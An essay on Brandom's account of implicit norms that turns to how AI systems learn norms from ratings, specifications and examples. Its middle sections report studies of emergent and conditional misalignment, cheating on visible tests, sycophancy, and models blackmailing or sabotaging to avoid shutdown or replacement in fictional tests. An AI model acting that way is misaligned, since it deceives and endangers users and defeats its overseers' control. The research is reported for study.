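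Hattiangadi's argument depends most on step 3. If Emma's attitude is only a disposition, the rest follows fairly easily. Brandom gives her some reason to read him this way, since he writes that speakers' abilities are "compounded out of reliable dispositions to respond differentially". But in another passage she quotes, he says that in some practices we may be able to specify what counts as a punishment only in normative terms. So her argument succeeds if Brandom must give a complete description of the hominids in non-normative terms, and he denies that he must. This denial creates a problem for him, because he told the story of the hominids to make implicit norms less mysterious, and the story can't do this if we have to describe them as having norms from the start.

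Hattiangadi and Turner both think that Brandom has only dispositions to work with. Turner concludes that we should give up on norms, but Hattiangadi thinks that Brandom dismissed dispositions too quickly, and that if someone can show how they allow for mistakes, his theory of meaning will have the foundation it needs.

### Norms that only participants can see

Salis replies that Hattiangadi asks her question from outside the practice, and this reply draws on Brandom's own view of norms. Brandom says in *Making It Explicit* that norms are in an important sense "in the eye of the beholder", so we can't first find out what the norms are and then ask what it is to acknowledge them. On this view, nobody could find norms from the position Hattiangadi takes. Salis adds that when theorists describe people as committed or entitled, they join the practice and supply new words for what its members were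 already doing.

This is a reasonable claim about our own practices. A person who refused to judge any chess move as legal or illegal, and only recorded where the pieces went, would be in a poor position to deny that chess has rules. The claim helps less with the hominids, because we don't take part in their practice and they can't tell us how they see it. Even if they have a perspective on the hut and the leaf, we still need to know what makes it a perspective on one norm rather than another.

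Turner could also point out that *hau* was visible only to people who took part in giving gifts and shared the belief, while an outsider saw only presents going back and forth. So a norm can't exist just because participants see it. Salis would need to show that norms differ from *hau*, perhaps because people could stop believing in *hau* and still talk, but couldn't talk without treating some claims as correct and others as incorrect.

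### Heath's two people

Heath objects to Brandom's starting point. According to Salis, Heath finds in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* a "background commitment" that people who make assertions already grasp in practice what it is to obey a rule. If so, Brandom describes the structure of language from within but does not explain where its norms come from. Heath looks for their source in the theory of social action, which studies how people act when each must consider what the others will do.

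Two colleagues who keep meeting in a narrow corridor might often step to the same side at first and bump into each other. After a while, each keeps to the right because they expect the other to do so. Game theorists call this pattern an equilibrium, meaning that neither person would do better by changing course alone. Keeping to the left would also be an equilibrium. According to Salis, Heath's model of two people who judge each other's moves by their expectations also has several possible equilibria.

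The colleagues' responses make sense to us in a way that the hominids' beatings may not. But expecting something *of* a person is different from predicting it. If a colleague is late every day, I will be surprised when he comes on time, but I won't feel that he has let me down. Turner, who himself recommends "an interactionist approach", could accept everything about the corridor and say that it involves only predictions and annoyance. Heath improves on Brandom if demands can develop from predictions between people who don't yet have any norms. If they can't, his two people also begin with an unexplained grasp of what they owe each other. Salis translates their expectations into commitments and entitlements, which makes the model fit Brandom's theory but assumes norms from the start.

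### A dissertation that changed sides

Reinikainen (2024), in *Making Meaning*, recalls that he began his doctoral work believing Brandom had solved most of the major problems in the philosophy of language, leaving only details and tricky objections. Turner's work convinced him that the idea of norms implicit in practices had to be "completely abandoned".

One of his reasons is that Brandom never argues directly that implicit norms exist. The objections to regulism and regularism show only that *if* there are any norms, some are implicit. Someone who finds implicit norms incredible can accept this conditional and conclude that there are no genuine norms.

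Reinikainen also separates what a norm requires from whether it binds anyone. He thinks Brandom can explain, at least in principle, how a whole community could be wrong about what its norms require, but not how a norm comes to bind people. If a norm binds them just because they all take it as binding, they can't be wrong about being bound. If they must also be correct to take it as binding, something must make them correct, and appealing to further attitudes starts a regress.

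Brandom's supporters can reply that we can't understand one another without holding one another to norms. Reinikainen takes his answer from Turner and Donald Davidson. Davidson imagined a speaker who talks as others do but feels no more obliged to than she does to walk upright. Suppose she points at a hare and says, "Nice rabbit." We have to decide whether she has mistaken the animal or uses "rabbit" for hares too. If we never allowed that she was mistaken, we would have to keep changing our account of what her words mean, and if we thought she was always mistaken, we couldn't tell what she meant by anything. So we choose the interpretation that makes the best sense of her words and beliefs together. Reinikainen thinks we can do this without holding her responsible for getting it right.

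This shows that we can interpret people without reproaching them. It doesn't remove norms in the broad sense of standards of correctness, since deciding that she has mistaken the animal means treating what she said as incorrect. But Brandom needs more than such standards, because he explains making a claim as taking on a responsibility. A broken thermometer also gives incorrect readings, and we allow for its errors without holding it responsible for them. Brandom thinks a speaker differs from a thermometer because she is responsible for what she says, whereas Davidson would say she differs in having beliefs and intentions. Reinikainen's case succeeds if we can make sense of beliefs and intentions without already treating people as responsible for them.

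Reinikainen finds one more argument for norms in *A Spirit of Trust*. Anyone who doubts that there are norms must make claims to express her doubt, and in making them she takes on commitments. He points out that this could mean either that she *ought* not to doubt or that she isn't really *able* to. He rejects the argument because having to treat one another as bound by norms doesn't imply that we are bound by them. Similarly, a judge may have to treat defendants as free to have acted otherwise, but this doesn't show that they were free.

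The judge could describe a world in which nobody is free, but it is harder for Turner to describe his denial of tacit norms without treating it as a claim he would have to defend or take back. He can say that he offers an explanation because it works, and that he would drop it if a better one came along. Brandom would say that Turner *should* drop it then, whether or not he would.

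## What feedback and written specifications each teach an AI system

Turner doubts that a newcomer could acquire an unstated norm from the way other people react to him. Companies that train AI systems rely on something similar when they collect ratings of a system's answers and adjust it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. They also write long documents about how it should behave. If Brandom's arguments are right, neither method is enough by itself, because written rules leave open how to apply them and any finite set of ratings fits many norms. Researchers have tested both methods, though not with Brandom in mind.

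### Learning from comparisons

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it by human authors. Developers call this stage pretraining. The model can then continue almost any document, but it may respond to a question with five more questions, because some documents go that way. Preference training makes it more useful:

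1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. They fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores have to predict people's choices by the formula below.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

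The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose a user asks whether his poem is any good. Answer A calls the poem wonderful, and answer B points out that the second verse drags. If A scores 1 and B scores 3, the formula predicts that a person will prefer B about 88 percent of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50 percent. Adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

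The reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, which raises the same problem a clerk has when he tries to work out a rule from his supervisor's nods. If people usually chose answers like B, they may have wanted honesty, criticism, or just more words. When the honest answers in the record are also the critical and long ones, people's choices fit all three explanations.

### How a specification enters training

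OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. Such a document can affect training in several ways.

Developers can use a written specification as a set of grading criteria. In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises answers under a randomly chosen principle, and the developers train it on the revisions. A model then chooses between two answers in place of a human rater, again under a randomly chosen principle, and the developers use its choices for preference training. In this second stage, the specification influences the system only through these comparisons.

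The model can also reason over the text. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) describes deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to do this with its o-series models and detailed safety rules. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, built their own version for comparison. Their model answered requests with the specification in its context, citing the sections it relied on. They then removed the specification and trained the model on its own reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to reason as if the text were still there.

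Finally, developers can train a model on documents *about* the specification, as in pretraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic does this with texts that discuss Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. They found that documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations did. They suggest this is because a model has already learned facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that assistants make things up.

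### One rule and twelve ways to read it

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 played a robot running an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, and the second requires it to obey orders unless that would break the first. A passenger had told the robot about a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety.

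To measure the problem, the researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules, such as one requiring a response to "support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five language models then judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations, and for the rules that divided them most, in more than 85 percent.

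He and colleagues then kept the rule and the conversation fixed and changed only the instructions for interpreting the rule. They adapted 12 strategies from the way courts read statutes, including narrow ones that keep to the literal words and broad ones that follow the rule's purpose. The judges' verdicts could shift considerably with the strategy. Without instructions, the judges tended to read rules broadly, but how broadly depended on the judge and the rule. In a test of the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, giving all the judges the same strategy usually reduced disagreement, though only a few of the 12 strategies did so for one of the rules.

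These changes were in the judges' verdicts, not in the behavior of a system trained on them. But Constitutional AI turns verdicts like these into training data, so interpreting the same principles differently could produce a different system.

The figures probably make the rules look worse than they are. One dissenter out of five was enough to prevent a consensus, and many ordinary conversations have little to do with the rules. If a user wants help with a spreadsheet, for example, it is unclear whether a correct formula would "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". One judge may fail the response because it shows no such desire, while another may pass it because it shows no other desire. Anthropic's original principles required only a choice of the better of two responses, which is easier to make. But even if this explains the figures, the judges still have to decide whether a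 rule applies at all, which is the clerk's problem with the blank middle-name line.

Agreement among judges also doesn't guarantee that they have read a rule as intended. If all five read it narrowly, they may agree on a verdict that the people who wrote it would reject, as the four friends at the restaurant agreed on $20. The researchers also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until different strategies gave more similar results. This made judgments more consistent, as the supervisor's second notice did in the office, but someone still has to decide which rewriting fits the rule's purpose.

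Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a clearly stated principle may not determine which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, or how much it weighs against others. Razeghi relies on research by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted the comparisons in preference data by whether the stated principles agreed, conflicted or gave no decisive reason to prefer either answer. A large share fell into the last two groups. Even when the principles all favored the same answer, labelers sometimes disagreed.

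Suppose the principles are "Be honest" and "Be kind", and a labeler has to choose between the two answers about the poem. If she picks B, the data will record that she preferred B, but not that she put honesty first or why she did. A company could then claim that its published principles had shaped the system, even though the labelers had made many of the important decisions.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found similar gaps in the specifications of leading companies. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and analyzed how twelve models responded. Where the models disagreed most, they violated specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The paper attributes this to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to rank the possible responses.

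One remedy is to add decided cases, as the common law does. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* reports that models trained on examples of correct and incorrect decisions as well as written rules became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. But a model with the right precedents still has to judge which ones a new case resembles, as Cardozo and Bartlett did.

Specifications can still be useful. For the other 36 rules in the first study, the judges were unanimous at least half the time. The results support the limited conclusion of the regress argument, that a text guides only those who can already apply it. A pretrained model has much of this ability before anyone shows it the text.

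### The same examples under a different instruction

Feedback has the opposite problem. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which means training it further on chosen examples. The examples were short math questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. The model then answered ordinary requests in Spanish and in capitals too.

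They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals, the model kept answering in Spanish but stopped capitalizing.

The examples were identical, so they couldn't have determined which habit the model would keep. A plausible explanation is that the instruction accounted for one of the habits. A child who hears "In this game we whisper" doesn't conclude that she should always whisper. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish answers less surprising, so training on them puts little pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

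In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method to teach good behavior from bad examples. They trained a model on programs that cheated by producing the right output only for one visible test. When the training requests asked for programs that would pass only that test, the model later cheated less on ordinary requests, and wrote correct programs more often, than it did without that instruction. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

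An instruction generally worked better the more strongly it had produced the unwanted behavior before training. In four of the five cases tested, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction had produced cheating before training, because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. The method can depend on small differences in wording. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted trait, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

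In these experiments the models imitated examples, and nobody rated their answers. But a set of ratings is also finite, so it too fits more than one pattern.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more alarming case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and gave no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

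*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two comparisons from the original study. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did the insecure code when the users in the examples requested it for educational purposes. So what a model learned from the same programs depended on the request, as with the Spanish answers.

Other researchers have found the effect well beyond code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in any of them made models broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores. Tan and colleagues produced it by training a model to express bad taste, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. In their experiments,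 telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broader effect.

But a model may pass the usual tests and still have learned the wrong pattern. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had not been trained on bad advice about boredom. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the usual questions. The figure was 25 percent when they asked it to put its answers in a template that looked like code.

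The educational examples were also less safe than they had seemed. GPT-4.1 models trained on them looked fine on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when a question came with a note about preparing for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. Models trained under the "malicious, evil" instruction could misbehave even after an innocent instruction, such as one to be direct and honest. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its own models. The hidden effect was often weaker, but didn't always disappear, when a model trained on answers it had written itself, as it does in reinforcement learning.

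Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, though much of the improvement turned out to come from a difference in answer length. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), which mixed ordinary chat into the training data, only one of six models showed a significant effect, at 18 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but notes that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

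These doubts make it hard to say how dangerous narrow training is, and it remains just as hard to say what a set of examples teaches. If the length of the answers can determine whether a model appears to recover, then what the model learns depends on features its trainers never meant to teach.

### Rewards as prices

A further objection applies even when the raters know exactly what they want. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that rewards can't teach a norm *as* a norm. Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

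1. Alignment training of this kind shapes a system only through the rewards it gives to the system's behavior.
2. A reward is an amount, so it can represent a violation only as a cost.
3. A system that chooses by weighing gains against costs will violate a norm whenever the gain is larger than the cost.
4. So training can instill a norm only as a price, which a large enough gain outweighs.

They illustrate this with an AI agent that handles someone's email and must keep his messages confidential while negotiating a deal for him. A person who accepts this norm doesn't weigh the value of the deal against the damage from a leak, because the deal isn't the right kind of reason for leaking. She might still pass on a message to prevent serious harm, so the norm isn't absolute. The norm also covers every way of revealing what the messages say, including paraphrases nobody has thought of yet, whereas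 rewards attach to particular acts.

People treat a norm differently from a price. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reported that when Israeli day-care centers began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Some of them apparently took the fine as a charge for extra care and no longer felt that they were imposing on the teachers.

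Baum and colleagues add that training cannot favor a system that always complies over one that complies only where somebody would notice a violation, because both produce the same training records.

They argue that a specification, even though it states the norm in words, is only an input. How the system responds to the text is part of its behavior, which rewards have shaped like everything else. This is the regress of rules in a new setting, and it seems right that a system can be given a rule without being governed by it. But this reasoning covers only training by reward. In a footnote, they accept that the argument about prices doesn't apply to training on demonstrations or on documents that explain norms, because neither puts a price on anything. This exception is large because Anthropic now relies on both.

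It is also questionable to infer how a system makes decisions from how it was rewarded. A parent pays a fine out of money she could have spent on something else, whereas a model doesn't receive its rewards and save them up. Training uses the scores to change how likely the model is to act in various ways, and afterward it may be so unlikely to leak a message that it never compares the leak with the deal. Baum and colleagues allow that something like a real constraint might develop inside a network, but they claim that nothing in the training selects for it.

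But the same is true of children, if we consider only their parents' smiles and frowns. A frown is unpleasant, but a girl could decide that a lie is worth a frown. Yet many children grow up to be people who wouldn't consider lying for money. If the frowns alone can't explain this, something else must, such as what the parents say about lying or what the child is like to begin with. A learner can weigh a reward or penalty against other gains, so neither conveys a norm by itself. Whether an AI system can still learn a norm from them depends on what the system is like when its training begins.

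### What pretraining contributes

Countless patterns fit any finite set of ratings. One possible reply is that a language model has already learned from human text, including what people write about honesty and tact, and so may favor the pattern people would have in mind. After enough comparisons like the one about the poem, it would learn to give honest criticism rather than to criticize only poems with two verses.

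There is good evidence that pretraining influences what models learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also traces the effect to a structure that exists before any harmful training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such structures. In four models, training on bad examples strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Amplifying a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found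 recurring stories about villains and domination.

This partly supports the reply. If a programmer secretly gave his clients unsafe code, we would hesitate to take his medical advice, so a model that generalizes from insecure code to general malice is doing so in a way people would recognize. But few people would infer malice from a fondness for recorder solos, or expect someone to become malicious when fishing is mentioned. Pretraining seems to give models the associations in human writing, including many that people wouldn't endorse.

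Kutasov and colleagues think this helps explain some of Claude's own failures. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test where an AI system learns that a company is about to shut it down. The researchers suspect that the models treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and do what an AI character would do. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

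It also isn't clear that pretraining favors norms without hidden exceptions. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), an earlier version of the argument about rewards, identifies two opposing tendencies. Models may learn simple patterns more readily, and "Never do this" is simpler than "Never do this except here". But they may also reuse existing abilities, and they are very good at telling contexts apart. The experiment with the fish recipes shows the effect this second tendency can have.

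### Examples with and without reasons

If a model can draw on what people have written about norms, it should learn more from an example that includes the reasons for acting well. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average in three fictional tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. First they trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Next they used examples in which the assistant also resisted but was more likely to discuss the values at stake, and the rate fell to about 3 percent.

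The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, so the difference must come from what accompanied the action. The researchers then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best results with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though they resembled the tests much less. The results depended heavily on one step in preparing the conversations, in which a model reread each draft alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

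Training on texts about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems also helped. It reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers' impression is that explaining principles can work better than demonstrating good behavior, and that doing both works best.

These are a company's results for its own models, and the researchers admit that they don't fully understand why the methods work. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways. But the difference between 15 and 3 percent is hard to explain if all that matters is which actions a model sees. The reasons seem to indicate what the behavior is an instance *of*, as "You always speak in Spanish" did for the math answers.

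The *SIGMA* experiments, by researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, compared general principles with criteria for particular cases. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a specification and had it invent difficult cases in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorized an action. The model also wrote detailed criteria for judging answers to each case. It then trained on these cases and judged its own answers.

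When the model judged answers only by the general specification, it became slightly more willing to carry out harmful tasks, and its harm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When it used only the criteria for each case, the score fell to 16.1, but the training made little difference in a separate test where an email agent could resort to blackmail or worse to avoid being replaced. When it used both, the harm score fell to 14.9, and misbehavior in the email test fell from 79.1 to 9.0 percent. So the specification had to be interpreted for particular cases, and the lessons from those cases carried over better when the model also used the specification. No human grader took part, and the model could teach itself in this way only because it could already apply the text fairly well.

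### Whether feedback does what text cannot

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People compared about 900 pairs of short clips, each time choosing the one that looked more like a backflip. Nobody had to write down which joints should move when, and probably nobody could have done it well.

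The robot needed feedback to learn the backflip because it couldn't read, so this case doesn't show that feedback can teach what text cannot. "Do a backflip" is a good instruction for a gymnast, and the people comparing the clips relied on understanding it. Like Sellars's trainers, they had a standard in mind before they began to reward anything. A language model can understand such an instruction too, so there is much less that only feedback can teach it.

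A good editor can tell helpful criticism of a poem from unhelpful criticism without being able to say what makes the difference. A model can learn the distinction from her choices when it couldn't from her rules. But it may learn to favor length instead, and a sentence from her about what she is looking for could prevent that. Neither her choices nor that sentence would be much use to a model that couldn't already generalize from a few cases roughly as she would. A model gets most of that ability from the record of how people have talked and corrected one another. This fits Brandom's claim that stated rules rest on a practical ability, but it gives less support to the idea that reward and punishment alone could produce such an ability.

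## Whether a language model can be bound by norms

Suppose the editor's choices do teach a model to criticize poems as she would. A user shows it his poem, and it answers that the second verse drags. The answer meets her standard, but a parrot might also happen to produce a sentence that meets it. So meeting the standard doesn't settle whether the model has made a claim, for which it now owes the user a reason.

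The user might find it useful to treat the model as committed to its answer. The model might also keep track of its own commitments and the user's. And it might be responsible for its answer, so that it ought to defend the criticism or take it back. These possibilities are separate. Passengers who notice that two entries in a train timetable are incompatible can stop relying on it, but the timetable keeps track of nothing, and they complain to the railway. A four-year-old can notice that her father has contradicted himself, though she is too young to be held to a contract.

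### Brandom on computers

Brandom opens *Making It Explicit* by asking who "we" are, and he counts dolphins, gaseous extraterrestrials and digital computers as possible members of the group. They would qualify if they could give and ask for reasons, whatever their origin or material.

He repeated this in a July 2018 interview, published as *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI* (Frápolli and Wischin 2019). He saw no reason in principle why a computer could not make claims, and rejected the American philosopher John Searle's view that artificial intelligence makes no sense without sentience. But he held that the members of a group do not make claims merely by treating some acts as appropriate and others as inappropriate, as he thinks some apes do. They must also distinguish what someone is committed to from what she is entitled to, and let commitments and entitlements pass from claim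 to claim and from speaker to speaker.

Brandom also thought it would be much easier for a computer to join our practices than for a group of computers to give their own messages meaning without our help. The easier case is the relevant one for language models, since they learn from human text.

His main doubt was about reasoning that new information can overturn, such as the inference that a struck match will light. He had discussed this at length in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), where he asks whether a programmer could build the ability to talk from simpler abilities that don't require language. A speaker has to update her beliefs when she learns something new, and almost anything might be relevant. Jerry Fodor calls a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching on the refrigerator gives every particle in the universe a new property, and we would never finish thinking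 if we had to check whether each such change mattered.

People ignore nearly all of these changes and still notice the few that matter. Brandom argues that only creatures with language can form concepts like "fridgeon", so only they need the ability to ignore such changes. That ability is therefore not one of the simpler ones a programmer could start from. He thinks people acquire it through training. If he is right, the argument counts against writing out a program for talking step by step, but not against a system that learns from examples.

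In the interview, which took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, he was still unsure whether neural networks, which language models are built on, were suited to this problem. Current chatbots normally handle the match example correctly as a user adds Brandom's complications one by one. This is weak evidence by itself, because the example has been in print for years, but chatbots also handle many everyday cases that no philosopher has written about.

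### Keeping score on a model

Brandom said in 2018 that computers were already "second-class members" of our community, because we use them to extend our senses and treat them as reporters. We can do much more of this with a language model. If a chatbot says that a bridge is closed, a user can infer that his bus will take a longer route, and can ask how this fits with the chatbot's earlier advice to drive across. We can determine from behavior whether such scorekeeping is useful. It is if the conclusions people draw from a model's answers are mostly true, or if the model's later answers mostly fit its earlier ones.

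Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models better than its rivals do. Researchers usually explain these models by distributional semantics, which holds that a word's meaning lies in the contexts where it occurs. Arai and Tsugawa think this describes how models process words but explains little about what meaning is. Truth-conditional semantics identifies a sentence's meaning with the conditions under which it would be true. In their view, models produce sentences independently of such conditions, so the theory would make those sentences meaningless. They find this counterintuitive. Other theories explain meaning by what a speaker intends, so to apply them we would first have to find intentions in the model. Brandom starts from inferences and norms, so his theory lets us leave open whether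 the model has a mind.

Someone who thinks a model's sentences mean nothing until a person reads them will reject the step about truth conditions. But even if the sentences are meaningful, it doesn't follow that the model means anything by them. A timetable's entries are meaningful, though the timetable doesn't mean anything by them. So the argument gives us a reason to keep score on models, but it doesn't give us a reason to count them as scorekeepers.

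Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on the models' training with human ratings. This fits poorly with Brandom's theory, which they want to apply, because Brandom rejects the idea that a community's agreement makes a claim correct. A model that says all acids contain oxygen is wrong even if everyone rates its answer highly.

### Whether a model keeps score itself

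A scorekeeper has to do more than produce consistent sentences. When Ann took back her claim about the acid, Ben had to work out which of her other commitments lapsed too. We could tell a model this story and ask for Ben's score and Cleo's. We could also put the model in Ann's place and see whether it withdraws the right claims.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined one short answer from Claude Sonnet to the question whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments. To test them, he made the model restate its position in morally loaded words and told it to assume a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but in his judgment it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". He concludes that such explanations are tools for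 people who give and ask for reasons, and that the models are not yet clearly participants in that practice. This is a careful reading of one exchange, so it doesn't show how often models fail in this way.

Larger studies have tested parts of the ability. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots factual questions and replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One chatbot, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. A scorekeeper should sometimes withdraw a claim when challenged, but here the user had given no reason, and a competent scorekeeper would have asked what entitled him to his doubt.

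In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues tested whether models can revise as they go. They split complete task instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Performance was 39 percent lower on average than when the models received the instructions all at once. The models tended to guess the missing details early and keep relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. In Brandom's terms, they held on to commitments that new information had defeated.

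Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures don't measure how well current models perform. But the studies show that we can measure these abilities separately. A model might be good at spotting a contradiction in someone else's argument and still give up its own correct answers too easily.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, thinks that no performance on such tests would be enough. He agrees with the main claim of the article he discusses, that language models don't understand language because they don't take part in the practices that give words their meaning. The article applies Brandom's criticism of regularism to the models, arguing that their output may fit the patterns of good inference perfectly, but fitting a pattern is not the same as following a norm. Sambrotta argues that training on human feedback doesn't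 change this, because it only adjusts the statistics.

Brandom's criticism doesn't quite support this conclusion. It applies to a child's habits as much as to a model's, so it can't by itself explain why the child follows norms and the model doesn't. Brandom also cares little about what goes on inside a speaker, as long as she can tell in practice what follows from what. Describing the model's workings as statistical doesn't show that it lacks this ability, just as describing a child's neurons wouldn't show that she lacks it.

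Sambrotta adds that models respond to another kind of norm, statistical norms about which words tend to occur together. But by Brandom's own argument, a statistical regularity isn't a norm. If a chatbot gives a true answer in a very unusual combination of words, nobody thinks it has made a mistake.

We could therefore judge from a model's behavior whether it keeps score, about as reliably as we judge whether a person can play chess. Some doubt would remain, because a model that tracks commitments in every conversation we try might lose track of them in the next, like the model that passed the usual tests but failed when fishing came up. We run a similar risk with people, but we know much more about how they tend to fail.

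### Whether a model can be responsible

Sambrotta's better point is about how people treat the learner. When adults correct a child who calls a cow a dog, they take her to have committed herself to something and expect her to answer for it, and she can ask them why the animal isn't a dog. A rater who prefers one answer to another causes a change in the model but doesn't ask it for a reason, and the model can't object that the rater only likes long answers.

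A chatbot can respond to objections, but Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that people still do everything normative in the exchange: only the person who receives the model's output enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens, and the output has whatever standing people give it. When a chatbot invents a court case, he would describe the result as fluent text that lacks any entitlement, not as a failure of reasoning.

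Fenoglio thinks that more capable models would not change this. He considers research on whether models can report on their own internal states. In one experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and looked for effects on its reports about itself. Lindsey found that the model's ability to report on its states was limited and very unreliable. Fenoglio replies that even reliable reports would not be commitments. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must have a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and where the speaker bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. In his view, no behavior could show that a system has such a position.

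He is right that behavior is not enough. Two people can send a passenger identical letters saying "We will refund your fare," but only the one the airline has authorized commits it to paying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had falsely told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after traveling. Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline to the commitment Moffatt had attributed to the chatbot, ordering it to pay him.

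The Air Canada case also bears on what a chatbot does when it appears to make a claim. According to Sambrotta, the article rejects the idea that chatbots make assertions on someone else's behalf, because usually no identifiable person or organization stands behind the words. Air Canada stood behind its chatbot's words, but nobody seems to stand in the same way behind a general-purpose chatbot's opinion of a poem. The article also denies that a model resembles a child who is beginning to speak, and concludes that the model's outputs only simulate assertion. Sambrotta proposes calling them "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitments.

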